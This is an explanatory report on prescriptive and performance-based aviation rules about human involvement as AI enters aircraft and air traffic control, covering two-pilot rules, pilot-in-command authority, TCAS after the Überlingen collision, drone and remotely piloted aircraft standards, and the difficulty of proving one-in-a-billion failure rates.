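# Performance-Based and Prescriptive Rules on Human Involvement in AI-Enabled Aviation

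## What is the difference between a prescriptive and a performance-based rule on human involvement?

Rules on human involvement in aviation govern who must take part in a flight or in air traffic control, and what they must do while machines do part of the work. A prescriptive rule states the specific person, action, equipment or limit required, such as two pilots on the flight deck. A performance-based rule states a required result and lets the regulated party, such as an airline or aircraft manufacturer, choose the method, which it must show achieves that result. The choice between the two matters more now that companies are building artificial intelligence into aircraft and air traffic systems. A two-pilot requirement stays the same however capable the machines become, whereas a performance-based rule allows the mix of people and machines to change if the regulated party can show that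 the new mix achieves the required result.

### Who writes the rules, and which texts bind

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency that grew out of the Chicago Convention of 1944, adopts international standards, which governments then write into national law. Airlines therefore deal with their national regulators and rarely with ICAO. The process takes time, and a majority of member countries can block a standard. When ICAO's Council adopted the second amendment to the safety management standards, member countries had until 4 November 2025 to register disapproval. A majority could have blocked any part of the amendment, and the rest was set to apply from 26 November 2026.

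In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates aviation and also runs air traffic control, so it oversees its own service. In Europe, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) does the technical work under *Regulation (EU) 2018/1139* (2018), usually known as the Basic Regulation.

Some of what these agencies publish is not legally binding. EASA's *Acceptable Means of Compliance (AMC) and Alternative Means of Compliance (AltMoC)* describes three levels of text. The top two are binding: the Basic Regulation, adopted by the European Parliament and the Council, and the implementing rules that the European Commission adopts under it. EASA adopts the lowest level, which is not binding. It includes the acceptable means of compliance, which are published ways to meet a requirement. The authorities must recognise a company that follows them as complying with the law.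 A company that uses its own method does not have this presumption of compliance. It needs the regulator's approval beforehand and, according to EASA's *FAQ n.19117*, must supply evidence that the method meets the intent of the rule.

The American counterpart is the advisory circular. The FAA's *Minimum Flightcrew* (1993), a circular on how many pilots a large aircraft needs, opens with the standard notice that it is "not mandatory and does not constitute a regulation".

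A company can also petition for an exemption from a binding rule under *14 CFR Part 11*. According to *A Quick Guide to Exemptions* (2011), the petitioner has to explain why granting the exemption would serve the public interest, and either why it would not harm safety or how the petitioner would provide an equivalent level of safety. The FAA's *Petition For Exemption Guide* describes an equivalent level of safety as one "at least equal" to what the rule provides.

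When no adequate rule exists, the FAA can write a special condition, a regulation for one particular aircraft design. The FAA (2024) did this for Gulfstream jets with large glass fittings in the passenger cabin, a feature that its airworthiness standards had not foreseen. It aimed for safety equivalent to the existing standards. Special conditions are one tool the FAA could use for AI on aircraft.

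### Two ends of a range

ICAO's *Safety Management Manual* (2018) illustrates the two kinds of rule with a pair of its own standards. The prescriptive one requires an airport to build a turn pad where a runway for larger aeroplanes has no taxiway at its end, so that aircraft can turn through 180 degrees. This is the only way to comply, and an airport that builds the pad doesn't have to provide any further analysis. Flight Safety Foundation (2008) quoted a blunter description of the prescriptive style: "You must have this piece of equipment. You can only go this fast." The performance-based standard requires an aeroplane to carry enough navigation equipment that, if any one item fails, the rest will still allow it to navigate. The airline can choose the equipment, but it has to give its authority data, often the manufacturer's, to show that the aircraft could still navigate after a failure.

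Regulators wrote many prescriptive rules to prevent a particular accident from happening again. *Regulatory Framework for a 'Performance-Based' Approach to Air Safety Management* acknowledges that this approach brought aviation to very good safety levels, but argues that growing complexity calls for a supplement. The usual complaint is that prescriptive rules struggle to keep up with new technology. Filip Cornelis, then the European Commission's director for aviation, told a conference covered by Runway Girl Network that "we cannot devise a rule for every possible technology".

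ICAO observes that most regulations contain both prescriptive and performance-based elements, and are performance-based to different degrees. A performance-based rule that comes with a detailed acceptable means of compliance works much like a prescriptive one for any company that follows the published method. Similarly, a prescriptive rule with a workable route to exemption works more like a performance-based one. It is more useful to ask how much a rule leaves open, and who has to prove what, than to classify it as prescriptive or performance-based.

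### One aim, three wordings

Suppose a regulator wants a safe response to an emergency in the cockpit, such as an engine fire or the collapse of a pilot. Here are three ways to write the rule, in illustrative wording:

- Two qualified pilots must remain at the controls throughout the flight.
- The crew's workload must stay manageable in any foreseeable emergency.
- The probability that an emergency ends without a safe recovery must stay below a stated figure.

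The two-pilot wording is easy to enforce because an inspector needs only minutes to check the crew list, the licences and whether anyone left a seat. The inspector does not need to judge whether the second pilot would have helped. An airline that flew with one pilot would break the rule even if it had an excellent automatic emergency system.

The workload wording resembles existing American law on aircraft design. Section 25.1523 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Minimum flight crew* (2014), requires a crew "sufficient for safe operation", considering individual workload, the ease of reaching and operating the controls, and the kind of operation. It does not specify a number of pilots. *Appendix D to Part 25* (2011) lists six workload functions: controlling the flight path, avoiding collisions, navigating, communicating, running the engines and systems, and making command decisions.

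Checking compliance here takes a certification team and a test programme. Under the approach the FAA recommended in 1993, the manufacturer first analyses the workload, for example by calculating the share of available time each task takes, and compares the new flight deck with one already proven in service. Pilots then fly the aircraft on representative routes, in bad weather and dense traffic, with simulated failures. The FAA urged manufacturers to include ordinary airline pilots in these tests. The resulting evidence is fairly soft, because the FAA considered precise measurement unsuitable and asked for coarse rankings of workload and the team's consensus that properly trained pilots could do all the listed tasks.

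Where operating rules require at least two pilots, the programme must also show that the remaining crew can land safely if one pilot becomes totally incapacitated at any point in the flight. The FAA noted that its design rules did not forbid a large transport aircraft with a single pilot, but that it had been reluctant to approve one, partly because of the accident record. In 51 cases of pilot incapacitation on airline flights between January 1980 and July 1989, the other pilot recovered the aircraft normally. The workload rule can therefore keep two pilots in the cockpit about as firmly as the two-pilot rule does, though a manufacturer could try to answer the safety concern behind it with better evidence.

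If the rule sets a probability, an inspector learns very little by standing on the flight deck. The inspector has to check estimates of how often each kind of emergency arises, how often the automation handles it, and how often the crew succeeds when the automation does not. Those estimates also have to be compared with flight records. European law already treats equipment somewhat like this. Under Annex II of *Regulation (EU) 2018/1139*, the more severe the effect of a failure on the aircraft and its occupants, the less probable the failure must be. That requirement covers systems and equipment, but a probability rule for the whole emergency would also need an estimate of how likely the pilot is to succeed, which is much harder to supply.

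Replacing the two-pilot wording with the probability wording means the company has more to prove and the regulator needs staff who can judge the proof. ICAO also warns of companies that set up a process to satisfy the letter of a performance-based rule but cannot show that it achieves the safety result.

### What a rule on human involvement can fix

"Human involvement" covers four separate questions: whether a person is present, who has authority, when that person must act, and who is responsible. A rule can settle one of these and leave the rest open.

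The two-pilot wording requires little more than presence, so two people could sit at the controls while a computer made every decision. Authority concerns who may decide and whose decision prevails when people and machines disagree, while responsibility concerns who is legally answerable for the outcome. In aviation, the pilot in command has both final authority over a flight and legal responsibility for it. The pilot in command does not have to be at the controls. On a long flight, a captain asleep in the crew bunk still holds that role while colleagues fly the aircraft.

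The FAA's 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* separates authority from responsibility. An AI system may have some authority to control parts of a flight, but it is never responsible for the outcome. Whoever designs and maintains the system is accountable, unless the law assigns accountability elsewhere. The FAA reasons that as automation takes over people's tasks, responsibility shifts from the human operator to the designer, who must therefore specify which duties stay with people. The FAA also rejects the idea of an AI copilot. A system can perform autopilot functions and change how a pilot works, but the FAA treats it as an algorithm or a computer. On that view, software cannot count as the second pilot under a rule requiring two, however well it flies.

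AIN's *FAA Issues First Artificial Intelligence Roadmap* (2024) points out that the FAA left the ethical use of AI out of its roadmap, whereas EASA wanted its own to consider liability as well as ethical and social issues.

"Human in the loop" means that the system cannot carry out an action until a person decides on or approves it, as when a computer proposes a new route and waits for the pilot to accept. "Human on the loop" means that the system acts by itself while a person monitors it and can intervene, roughly as a pilot does with an autopilot. "Takeover" is the moment when a person resumes a task that automation was performing, for example, when the autopilot disconnects and the pilot starts to fly by hand.

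Either style of rule can use any of these terms. A regulator can prescribe a human in the loop outright, or set a safety result and let the applicant show that a human on the loop achieves it. A rule can also require a person to monitor a system without specifying how quickly that person must be able to take over, in which case the monitor may guarantee little.

### Conventional automation and systems that learn

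Regulators wrote most existing rules for conventional automation, meaning systems whose behaviour engineers specify in advance. The engineers start with requirements for the whole aircraft and derive from them the requirements for each system, then for each piece of software or hardware. At every step they can explain why the lower requirement serves the higher one. This link between requirements is called traceability, and the industry's software standards for aircraft and ground-based air traffic systems depend on it.

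These AI-based systems get their behaviour from data. Developers choose a model and train it, and the result may be a neural network, which consists of many numerical weights used in simple arithmetic. The FAA describes the links between the system's requirements and these weights as broken, because nobody can derive the weights from the requirements, or trace them back to confirm that together they cover everything the system should do. Failure analysis is also harder, because engineers may be unable to identify the system's abnormal behaviour in advance. Collision avoidance has already changed in this way. Older systems that warn pilots of nearby traffic relied on an algorithm that engineers designed around scenarios, while the newer ACAS X standards use weighted risk models produced by machine learning.

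The *Certification Research Plan for AI Applications*, which the FAA prepared with NASA, lists other problems with applying the old software standards to such systems. The standards call for comprehensive tests over typical input ranges, which are hard to define when the inputs are vast or changing, and they have no provisions for training data. The plan also includes a lack of repeatable, deterministic results, but not every system has this problem. The FAA's later roadmap distinguishes learned AI, which developers train and then freeze before it enters service, from learning AI, which keeps changing in operation. A frozen algorithm can be deterministic, but it lacks a written account of why it gives the output it does. No regulator can approve every version of learning AI beforehand, and the FAA regards it as a research topic that may need new regulations, such as recurrent certification.

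The FAA expects its performance-based rules on aircraft equipment to be adequate for learned AI without changes. They require any system, including a neural network, to perform its intended function, and they require the designer to reduce the risk from failures to an acceptable level. The guidance on software and complex hardware, which covers the accepted ways of proving that a system meets these requirements, falls short for learned AI. For now, the FAA relies on heavy stress testing of the component, the system and the whole aircraft, and on starting with lower-risk uses such as experimental aircraft and small drones.

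This affects the three wordings of the emergency rule differently. An inspector can check that there are two pilots regardless of the software on board. The workload and probability wordings both depend on predicting what the automation will do in an emergency and when it will leave the task to the crew. The FAA wants pilots to understand well how their automation operates and malfunctions, but a designer who cannot list a learned system's malfunctions will struggle to teach pilots about them.

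## Which current rules require a particular person to be in charge or to act?

Many separate legal texts assign roles to people in aviation, and regulators wrote most of them before anyone proposed AI for flight. The table sorts the main rules by presence, authority, trigger (the event that obliges someone to act) and responsibility. "14 CFR" means Title 14 of the US Code of Federal Regulations, which covers aviation.

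| Rule | Requirement | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| 14 CFR 91.3, with ICAO and EU counterparts | One pilot has the final say and answers for the flight | Authority and responsibility |
| 14 CFR 121.385 | At least two pilots on every US airline flight | Presence |
| 14 CFR 25.1523 and Appendix D | Enough crew for the workload, as shown by the manufacturer | Presence, with the number left to evidence |
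| 14 CFR 91.113(b) | Pilots watch for other aircraft and avoid them | Trigger |
| Controller licensing | Only qualified people may control traffic | Authority |
| Separation minima | Controllers keep aircraft a set distance apart | Trigger |
| Collision-avoidance advisories | Pilots follow the machine's instruction, even against a controller's | Trigger; also suspends the controller's responsibility |
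| Part 107, one aircraft per pilot | Nobody flies two small drones at once | Presence |
| Part 107, line of sight | Someone on the ground can see the drone throughout | Presence |
| Chicago Convention, Article 8 | Each country overflown must authorise a pilotless aircraft | Authority, held by the state |
| ICAO standards for remotely piloted aircraft | One remote pilot in command for each aircraft at any time | Presence, authority and responsibility |

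### The pilot in command

The basic American rule is section 91.3, reproduced as it stood in June 2026 in eCFR's *Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command*. It holds the pilot in command directly responsible for how the aircraft is operated and gives that pilot "final authority" over it. In an emergency that needs immediate action, the pilot may break any of the general operating rules in Part 91 as far as the emergency requires. The pilot has to explain the deviation in writing only if the FAA asks.

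Section 121.533 also gives an airline captain full control over the other crew members and their duties during the flight, even duties that the captain isn't certificated to perform (GPO, 2014).

Annex 2 to the Chicago Convention, which contains ICAO's rules of the air, gives the pilot in command the same final authority and responsibility. The pilot may depart from the rules only where safety makes it absolutely necessary. The EU's Standardised European Rules of the Air repeat this almost word for word. imibo's *RPAS Pilot-in-Command* also quotes EASA's description of the pilot in command as responsible for the safety of the crew, passengers and cargo.

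None of these provisions distinguishes the pilot's decisions from the automation's. The FAA argued in its 2024 roadmap that responsibility moves towards the designer as machines take over tasks, but section 91.3 makes no such adjustment. A captain whose autopilot makes an error is still directly responsible for the operation, although investigators and courts can also blame the manufacturer.

### Two pilots, or enough pilots

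For US airlines, section 121.385(c) requires at least two pilots and says the airline must designate one as pilot in command and the other as second in command. The wording in GPO (2010) matches the copy that CustomsMobile, an unofficial site, checked in February 2026. Under paragraph (b), when the rules require two functions that each need a certificate, one person cannot meet the requirement by doing both at the same time. Section 121.543 requires the required crew to stay at their stations during take-off, landing and cruise, with exceptions for operational duties, physiological needs and rest with a relief pilot.

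Charter and commuter operators need a second in command on aircraft with ten or more passenger seats, according to eCFR's *Composition of flight crew*. For private flights, the FAA's *Notice of Policy Change and Rescission of Single-Pilot Training Exemptions* (2026) describes two sources of the requirement. Pilots must obey the operating limitations in the aircraft's type certificate, which may specify two pilots. Section 91.531 also requires a second in command on aircraft above 12,500 pounds, though eCFR lists an exception for those certificated for one pilot.

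Similar aircraft can need different numbers of pilots because they are certified under different standards. Some variants of the Cessna Citation 500 series are certified under Part 23, the standards for smaller aeroplanes, and one pilot may fly them if they carry specified extra equipment. Others are certified under Part 25, the standards for transport aircraft, and need two pilots. The FAA granted exemptions from the two-pilot requirement for over forty years, but announced in September 2026 that it would end them.

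EU rules for commercial flights at night or under instrument flight rules also require two pilots on all turbojets, and on turboprops with more than nine passenger seats.

Under Section 25.1523, the design rule, crew size instead depends on the manufacturer's workload evidence. Besides the six workload functions, Appendix D lists ten factors that the FAA must weigh. In the June 2026 copy on CustomsMobile, one factor is how far automation can isolate a hydraulic or electrical failure without the crew having to act. Better automation can therefore count towards a smaller crew.

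The flight engineer, who sat behind the pilots and managed the engines and systems, disappeared from new designs after this test replaced a fixed number. Section 121.387 requires an engineer on aircraft weighing more than 80,000 pounds if the FAA approved the type before 1964. For later types, it refers the question to section 25.1523, and manufacturers showed that two pilots could manage newer jets. A similar showing would not let a U.S. airline drop the second pilot, because section 121.385 would still prohibit one-pilot flights even if a manufacturer won approval for a one-pilot transport aircraft.

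### Watching for traffic, and keeping it apart

Section 91.113(b) requires everyone operating an aircraft to stay vigilant to "see and avoid" other aircraft whenever the weather permits. This applies even under instrument flight rules, when a controller may already be keeping aircraft apart. ICAO's and the EU's rules of the air similarly leave the pilot in command responsible for taking the action that will best avert a collision.

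The rule doesn't specify how often a pilot must look outside or how soon a pilot must spot another aircraft, although the duty sounds absolute. It also depends on human eyesight, which is a weak safeguard at jet speeds. Two airliners flying towards each other at 480 knots each close at 16 nautical miles a minute, so a pilot who spots the other aircraft four nautical miles away has 15 seconds to recognise the danger and move. High-altitude traffic therefore relies mainly on controllers to keep aircraft apart.

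Controllers need personal qualifications. In the United States, Part 65 bars anyone from working as a tower controller for civil traffic without the right credential or certificate. The controller must also hold a rating for that particular tower, or have qualified for the position and work under someone who holds the rating. Part 65 limits shifts, normally to ten consecutive hours. ICAO's Annex 1 sets an international model for controller licences, and *Regulation (EU) 2015/340* requires them in Europe, with endorsements tied to the unit where the controller works. These provisions specify who may work as a controller but not how many must be on duty, a gap that mattered in the accident described below.

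Separation minima are among the most prescriptive rules. ICAO's standard radar minimum is 5 nautical miles horizontally, which authorities can reduce to 3 where the surveillance equipment is good enough. The vertical minimum is 1,000 feet, or 2,000 feet at high altitude unless the aircraft and airspace meet stricter standards for measuring height. The FAA's controller handbook uses similar figures. A controller who lets two aircraft at the same height come within 4 miles where the minimum is 5 has lost separation, even if the aircraft were never likely to collide.

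The separation minima require controllers to act before aircraft get too close, but let them choose whether to turn, climb or slow an aircraft. Regulators can also decide that some flights don't need a controller's permission. According to PortNews' *Drones no longer need air traffic control clearance across much of the port of Rotterdam* (2026), authorised commercial operators there have registered flights in a digital system since 26 November 2026, instead of obtaining a clearance and staying in radio contact.

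### When the pilot must obey the machine

Airliners carry an airborne collision avoidance system, commonly TCAS II, as a last defence against collision that works independently of controllers. It interrogates the transponders of nearby aircraft and estimates how soon they will come dangerously close. It first issues a traffic advisory, which prompts the pilots to look for the other aircraft. If the danger grows, it issues a resolution advisory, an instruction to climb, descend or limit vertical speed. When both aircraft have the system, the two units coordinate so that one crew is told to climb and the other to descend. The design assumes that pilots respond to the first resolution advisory within about five seconds.

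That coordination works only if both crews comply. On the night of 1 July 2002, a Bashkirian Airlines Tupolev Tu-154 carrying 69 people, many of them schoolchildren, and a DHL Boeing 757 freighter with two pilots were converging at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. The Swiss company Skyguide was controlling both from Zurich, where one controller was handling two workstations while his colleague rested. He was busy with a delayed Airbus on the other screen. Maintenance had disabled the main telephone lines and the visual alert that should have warned him of the conflict. A controller in Karlsruhe saw the danger but could not get through to Zurich by phone.

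The German accident investigation bureau, the BFU, reconstructed the last minute in its 2004 report:

- About 50 seconds before impact, both crews received traffic advisories.
- Seven seconds later, the controller told the Tupolev to descend quickly because of crossing traffic.
- Another seven seconds later, the Tupolev's TCAS instructed its crew to climb, and the Boeing's instructed its crew to descend.

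The Boeing's pilots followed their TCAS advisory to descend. In the Tupolev, one pilot pointed out that TCAS had issued a climb advisory, and another replied that the controller was guiding them down. The controller, who could not see the advisories, repeated his instruction and turned his attention back to the Airbus. The Boeing's crew reported their TCAS descent 13 seconds before impact, too late for him to help. The aircraft collided at about 35,000 feet, and all 71 people died.

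The Tupolev crew's choice had a basis in their operations manual, which described correctly following the controller's instructions, along with looking out, as the most important protection against collision and treated TCAS as an additional aid. The BFU found the international and national rules on TCAS incomplete and partly contradictory. It also blamed Skyguide's management for tolerating one-controller night shifts for years. In 2007 a Swiss court convicted four Skyguide employees of negligent homicide, so legal responsibility extended well beyond the controller on duty.

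In January 2001, a Japan Airlines captain followed a controller's mistaken order to descend despite a TCAS advisory to climb. His aircraft narrowly missed another, and the violent manoeuvres injured about 100 people. In October 2002, the BFU asked ICAO to require pilots to follow resolution advisories whatever a controller told them. ICAO settled the point in November 2003 by amending its *Procedures for Air Navigation Services* on aircraft operations. Pilots must now follow the advisory immediately, even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction, and must never manoeuvre in the opposite direction.

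The pilot may refuse a resolution advisory if following it would endanger the aircraft. Warnings of a stall, wind shear or approaching ground also take priority over the advisory. Once a pilot reports a resolution advisory, the controller must not try to alter the aircraft's path until the conflict is over. The controller is also no longer responsible for separating that aircraft from others affected by the manoeuvre.

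The EU put these duties into binding law. The American regulation, section 91.123, is looser. It permits a pilot to depart from a clearance in response to a resolution advisory but does not require the pilot to follow the advisory. The FAA relies on guidance and airline training for the rest.

Engineers later also changed the software so that it better detects a crew flying against its advisory and can reverse its instruction to the other aircraft. Airbus added an autopilot mode that flies the manoeuvre.

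The case for obeying TCAS here is narrow and doesn't show that people should defer to machines in general. TCAS had information that the controller lacked, coordinated its advice with the other aircraft, and needed a response within seconds. If one crew departed from that advice, the other crew's correct response could be fatal. The duty to follow the advice doesn't depend on how engineers produced the logic, so it also covers the newer ACAS X.

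### Small drones

In the United States, Part 107 covers most commercial drones under 55 pounds. Nearly all of Part 91, including section 91.3, does not apply to these aircraft, according to the eCFR. Part 107 instead gives final authority to a remote pilot in command, who must make sure that a loss of control would pose no undue hazard, according to RotaryXC's training guide *Remote PIC Responsibilities*. Someone without a certificate may fly the drone under supervision only if the remote pilot in command can immediately take direct control.

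Section 107.35 bars anyone from flying, commanding or acting as visual observer for more than one drone at a time. Section 107.31 requires the remote pilot and the person at the controls to be able to see the drone throughout the flight, with no aid other than glasses or contact lenses. They must be able to tell where it is and which way it is heading, and to check the air around it for traffic. A visual observer may do the watching for them.

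The FAA can waive either limit if the applicant shows that the flight can be safe under the waiver's terms, but it cannot waive the line-of-sight limit for carrying other people's property for payment. The proposed Part 108 would replace these case-by-case waivers with standing rules for flights beyond visual line of sight.

The EU's consolidated drone regulation, available on its legal database EUR-Lex (2025), defines visual line of sight by its purpose, as contact that lets the remote pilot steer clear of aircraft, people and obstacles. The remote pilot therefore performs see-and-avoid from the ground. In British law, which inherited the EU text, the UK CAA's *UAS.OPEN.060 Responsibilities of the remote pilot* also requires the pilot to stop the flight if it puts others at risk.

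For the lowest-risk flights, which need no prior authorisation, the UK regulator's *AMC1 UAS.OPEN.060(2)(d) Responsibilities of the Remote Pilot* calls for one drone at a time, no autonomous flight, and a pilot able to take control at any moment. The one-drone limit resembles the American one but has less legal force, because it appears in an acceptable means of compliance and not in the regulation itself.

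### Crossing borders without a pilot on board

Article 8 of the 1944 Chicago Convention forbids flying a pilotless aircraft over another country without that country's special authorisation, and requires governments to control such flights so that they don't endanger civil aircraft. The foreword to the Civil Aviation Authority of Fiji's *Operation of Aircraft* (2025) explains that the article applies to every unmanned aircraft, whether a remote pilot or a computer is flying it. Article 8 therefore doesn't require anyone to be at the controls.

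ICAO's rules of the air set out a procedure for this veto. The operator needs authorisation from each country on the route and normally has to apply at least seven days before the flight, as ICAO (2025) told a workshop in Nairobi. On the form San Marino adopted in *CAR OPS 4* (San Marino CAA, 2022), the operator gives details including the aircraft's ability to detect and avoid traffic, the location of its remote pilot stations, and the procedures for a failed control link.

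Newer standards in Part IV of Annex 6 define the human role on international flights by remotely piloted aircraft with full airworthiness certificates. According to ICAO's summary when its Council adopted them in 2024, these and earlier standards together require a licensed remote pilot, a certificate of airworthiness and an operator certificate. Under Fiji's standard, which follows the ICAO text closely, the operator may at any given time designate only one remote pilot in command for an aircraft, and that person may control only one aircraft. Command can pass between people during a long flight, but the pilot handing over to another station remains responsible until the new pilot confirms control.

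The same text lets operators vary their fuel reserves or choice of alternate airports if a risk assessment demonstrates an equivalent level of safety. It has no such clause for the limit of one aircraft per pilot, and Fiji's preface allows alternative methods only where the document specifically provides for them.

If the control link fails, the aircraft must be able to follow a predictable, pre-programmed path, and the remote pilot must tell air traffic control as soon as practicable. The remote pilot in command is responsible for the aircraft from the moment it is ready to move until it stops and its engine shuts down. The rule has no exception for a lost link, so the pilot can be responsible for the aircraft while unable to control it.

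These standards were due to apply from 26 November 2026. Fiji's foreword and Uniting Aviation's *Paving the way for safe and efficient remotely piloted aircraft systems* give that date, and the Nairobi presentation gives only the year. The adopted text took effect in July 2024, after the period for registering disapproval ended. It is therefore reasonable to treat the standards as applicable now. However, these sources all predate November 2026 and do not show how many countries had national rules ready or had issued operator certificates.

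The remote pilot licence was in place by March 2026, but ICAO was still finalising provisions for air traffic integration, detect-and-avoid equipment, control links and airports, according to Unmanned Airspace's *ICAO “agrees foundational principles of RPAS integration”* (2026). In Fiji's text, the sections on carrying passengers and on cabin crew are "reserved for future use". Aircraft that fly themselves without a remote pilot appear to fall outside Part IV and to be governed by Article 8 and national law.

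ICAO's Legal Committee returned to the subject in October 2026 and called for more work on how the Chicago Convention applies to aircraft with no pilot on board, to avoid inconsistent national rules (Thome, 2026, *ICAO prepares international legal framework for transformative changes in civil aviation*).

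## How can a safety target replace a fixed human role, and how would anyone prove it was met?

Regulators already set probability targets for aircraft systems, so their method is the obvious starting point for arguing that a machine can do part of a pilot's job.

### From a hazard to a number

The method is based on 14 CFR 25.1309 in the United States and its close European counterpart, CS 25.1309, which cover the systems of large aeroplanes. The FAA amended its version in August 2024 in a final rule (Federal Register, 2024). Its advisory circular, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), followed three days later.

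Engineers look at what each system does and ask how it could go wrong. An altitude display, for example, could go blank, or it could show a wrong altitude that looks right, which is usually worse. They call each outcome a failure condition and grade it by its effect on the aircraft and the people in it. The grade sets the highest probability of that failure condition the regulator will accept.

| Severity | Effect | Highest average rate per flight hour |
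|---|---|---|
| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins, or significantly more work for the crew | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Much smaller margins, a crew too overloaded to rely on, or serious injury to a few people | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | About 1 in 1 billion |

The law requires a catastrophic failure condition to be "extremely improbable", but the number for that phrase appears in the non-binding guidance, not in the law itself. CustomsMobile's *Equipment, systems, and installations* reproduces Section 23.2510, the equivalent for smaller aeroplanes, which also uses words instead of numbers: "extremely improbable" for catastrophic conditions, "extremely remote" for hazardous ones and "remote" for major ones.

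The one-in-a-billion figure comes from a rough calculation. Regulators found in the accident record about one serious accident per million flight hours from operational and airframe-related causes. They attributed about a tenth of those to aircraft systems, or one per 10 million hours. Then they assumed, fairly arbitrarily, that an aircraft has about 100 potentially catastrophic failure conditions, and divided the allowance among them. The target therefore applies to each failure condition separately, and an aircraft with 100 conditions that all just met it would have a catastrophic system failure about once in 10 million hours.

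This performance-based rule also contains a fixed requirement that no single failure may cause a catastrophe, however unlikely the applicant can show that failure to be.

Some hazards cannot be assessed against a probability target. The FAA exempts certain emergency exit and lighting equipment from the probability requirement because so many factors can lead to an evacuation that nobody can estimate how likely each scenario is. Instead, it requires specific design features or reliability demonstrations for that equipment. The FAA could likewise prescribe requirements for an applicant proposing a smaller crew if nobody can calculate a credible probability.

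### Where people enter the calculation

People affect both the severity of a failure and the probability of a catastrophe. A failure that an alert crew can handle easily is less severe than the same failure with nobody watching, and a catastrophe is less likely because it happens only if the crew fails to stop it. Section 25.1309 therefore requires the aircraft to give the crew information about unsafe conditions in time for them to act.

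A companion rule, section 25.1302, covers the equipment the crew uses. The manufacturer must show that trained pilots can safely do every task the equipment is meant for. The controls and information must be clear, and usable at the speed the task demands. The equipment must behave predictably and unambiguously, and let the crew intervene. As far as practicable, the design must also help pilots manage the mistakes they can reasonably be expected to make.

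Section 25.1302 sets no probability target. It matters for AI because a learned system could meet such a target and still not comply with this section if pilots can't tell what the system is about to do.

The FAA's 1988 circular, which the 2024 one cancelled, allowed analysts to assume that the crew would act correctly if they had time to act, could do so without neglecting other safety tasks, and did not need exceptional skill or strength. The FAA considered it infeasible to estimate crew error numerically, so in practice analysts treated a crew action that met these conditions as certain to succeed.

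After two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, Congress told the FAA to emphasise clear documentation of certain failure modes and of how long pilots take to respond to them. The FAA's 2024 circular carries out that instruction.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. An automatic system that guides an airliner down towards the runway steers it below the safe path once in 10 million flight hours. The aircraft will then hit the ground if nobody intervenes, so the target is one unrecovered failure in a billion flight hours.

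Let *f* be the rate at which the automation fails and *r* the probability that a person notices and recovers. The rate of unrecovered failures is:

*f* × (1 − *r*)

| Case | *f* per flight hour | *r* | Unrecovered failures | Against the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot recovers 99 times in 100 | 1 in 10 million | 0.99 | 1 in 1 billion hours | Just meets it |
| Pilot recovers 9 times in 10 | 1 in 10 million | 0.9 | 1 in 100 million hours | 10 times too many |
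| One failure in ten also misleads the pilot | 1 in 10 million | 0.901 on average | About 1 in 100 million hours | About 10 times too many |

The drop from 0.99 to 0.9 means that the pilot misses one failure in ten instead of one in a hundred. In a fleet that flies 10 million hours a year, the automation fails about once a year, so the fleet would lose an aircraft about once a decade rather than once a century. To make up the difference, the manufacturer would have to build automation that fails a tenth as often.

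In the last case, a faulty height sensor causes one in ten of the failures. The same sensor feeds the pilot's display, which therefore shows a normal approach while the aircraft sinks. The pilot recovers from only one in ten of these failures, perhaps after a glance out of the window, and still recovers from 99 in 100 of the rest. The average recovery rate is 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.901.

Better training for the ordinary failures would hardly help here. Even if the pilot caught every one of them, the misleading failures alone would produce nine unrecovered failures per billion hours. The manufacturer has to change the design, for example by giving the display its own sensor. More generally, *r* has to be the chance of recovery from the specific failure, because a pilot's general record consists mostly of easier cases. Experiments have to measure how often real crews recover when they take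 over a problem from automation, and the results vary widely.

The same calculation shows how a target could replace a fixed role. Suppose the captain alone recovers nine times in ten, and a second pilot catches nine in ten of the failures the captain misses. Together they recover 99 times in 100. A warning system that catches the same share of the captain's misses would, for this one hazard, give an equivalent level of safety with one fewer pilot.

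The applicant would then have to repeat the argument for every hazard where the second pilot helps, including the captain's collapse, when nobody would be left to respond to a warning system.

### Three billion hours

Suppose a manufacturer wants to prove the one-in-a-billion figure by testing and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is λ per hour, the chance of getting through *T* hours without a failure is e^(−λ*T*). To be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than λ, the manufacturer needs that chance to be 5% or less, so *T* must be at least (ln 20)/λ, or about 3/λ. For one failure per billion hours, that is about three billion hours.

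A thousand aircraft each flying 3,000 hours a year would need a thousand years to log the required 3 billion hours. One failure in that time would raise the requirement to about 4.7 billion hours.

Butler and Finelli, both at NASA's Langley Research Center, gave the classic statement of the problem in their 1993 paper *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, which also examined possible solutions. They calculated how long a tester should expect to wait for the first failure of a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. The expected wait was about 114,000 years with ten copies running side by side, and still 114 years with 10,000 copies.

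Testers usually find a bug, fix it, and use the falling failure rate to predict how reliable the program has become. Butler and Finelli applied this method to an earlier experiment in which six fixes had cut one program's failures from nearly every input to fewer than one in a thousand. If the trend continued, the program would reach the required reliability after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years of testing.

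They also considered tests that run faster than real time. This works in principle for a system that receives an input once a month, but a flight control computer handles ten or more inputs a second.

Computing has become much cheaper since then. Ten thousand machines, each simulating flight at a thousand times real speed, would get through three billion hours in under two weeks. But the result would depend on how accurately the simulation represented weather, traffic and sensor faults, and a simulation is most likely to leave out the rare combinations that cause accidents. Someone also has to decide whether each output was correct, and tests that include a human pilot have to run in real time.

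Testing the parts of the calculation separately does help. In the worked example, showing that the automation fails no more than once in 10 million hours takes 30 million failure-free hours, which a large fleet could accumulate. Showing that pilots recover at least 99 times in 100 takes 299 trials without a failed recovery, which is feasible in a simulator if the trials are independent and the crews don't know what is coming. But multiplying the two results is valid only if the trials reproduce the failures that occur in service, including the misleading ones.

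Littlewood similarly concluded in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that the reliability anyone can scientifically justify claiming for software in general is "relatively modest".

### What regulators accept in place of the test

Regulators accept indirect evidence because nobody can run the full test. Most forms of this evidence were developed for conventional software, and all of them are harder to apply to learned systems.

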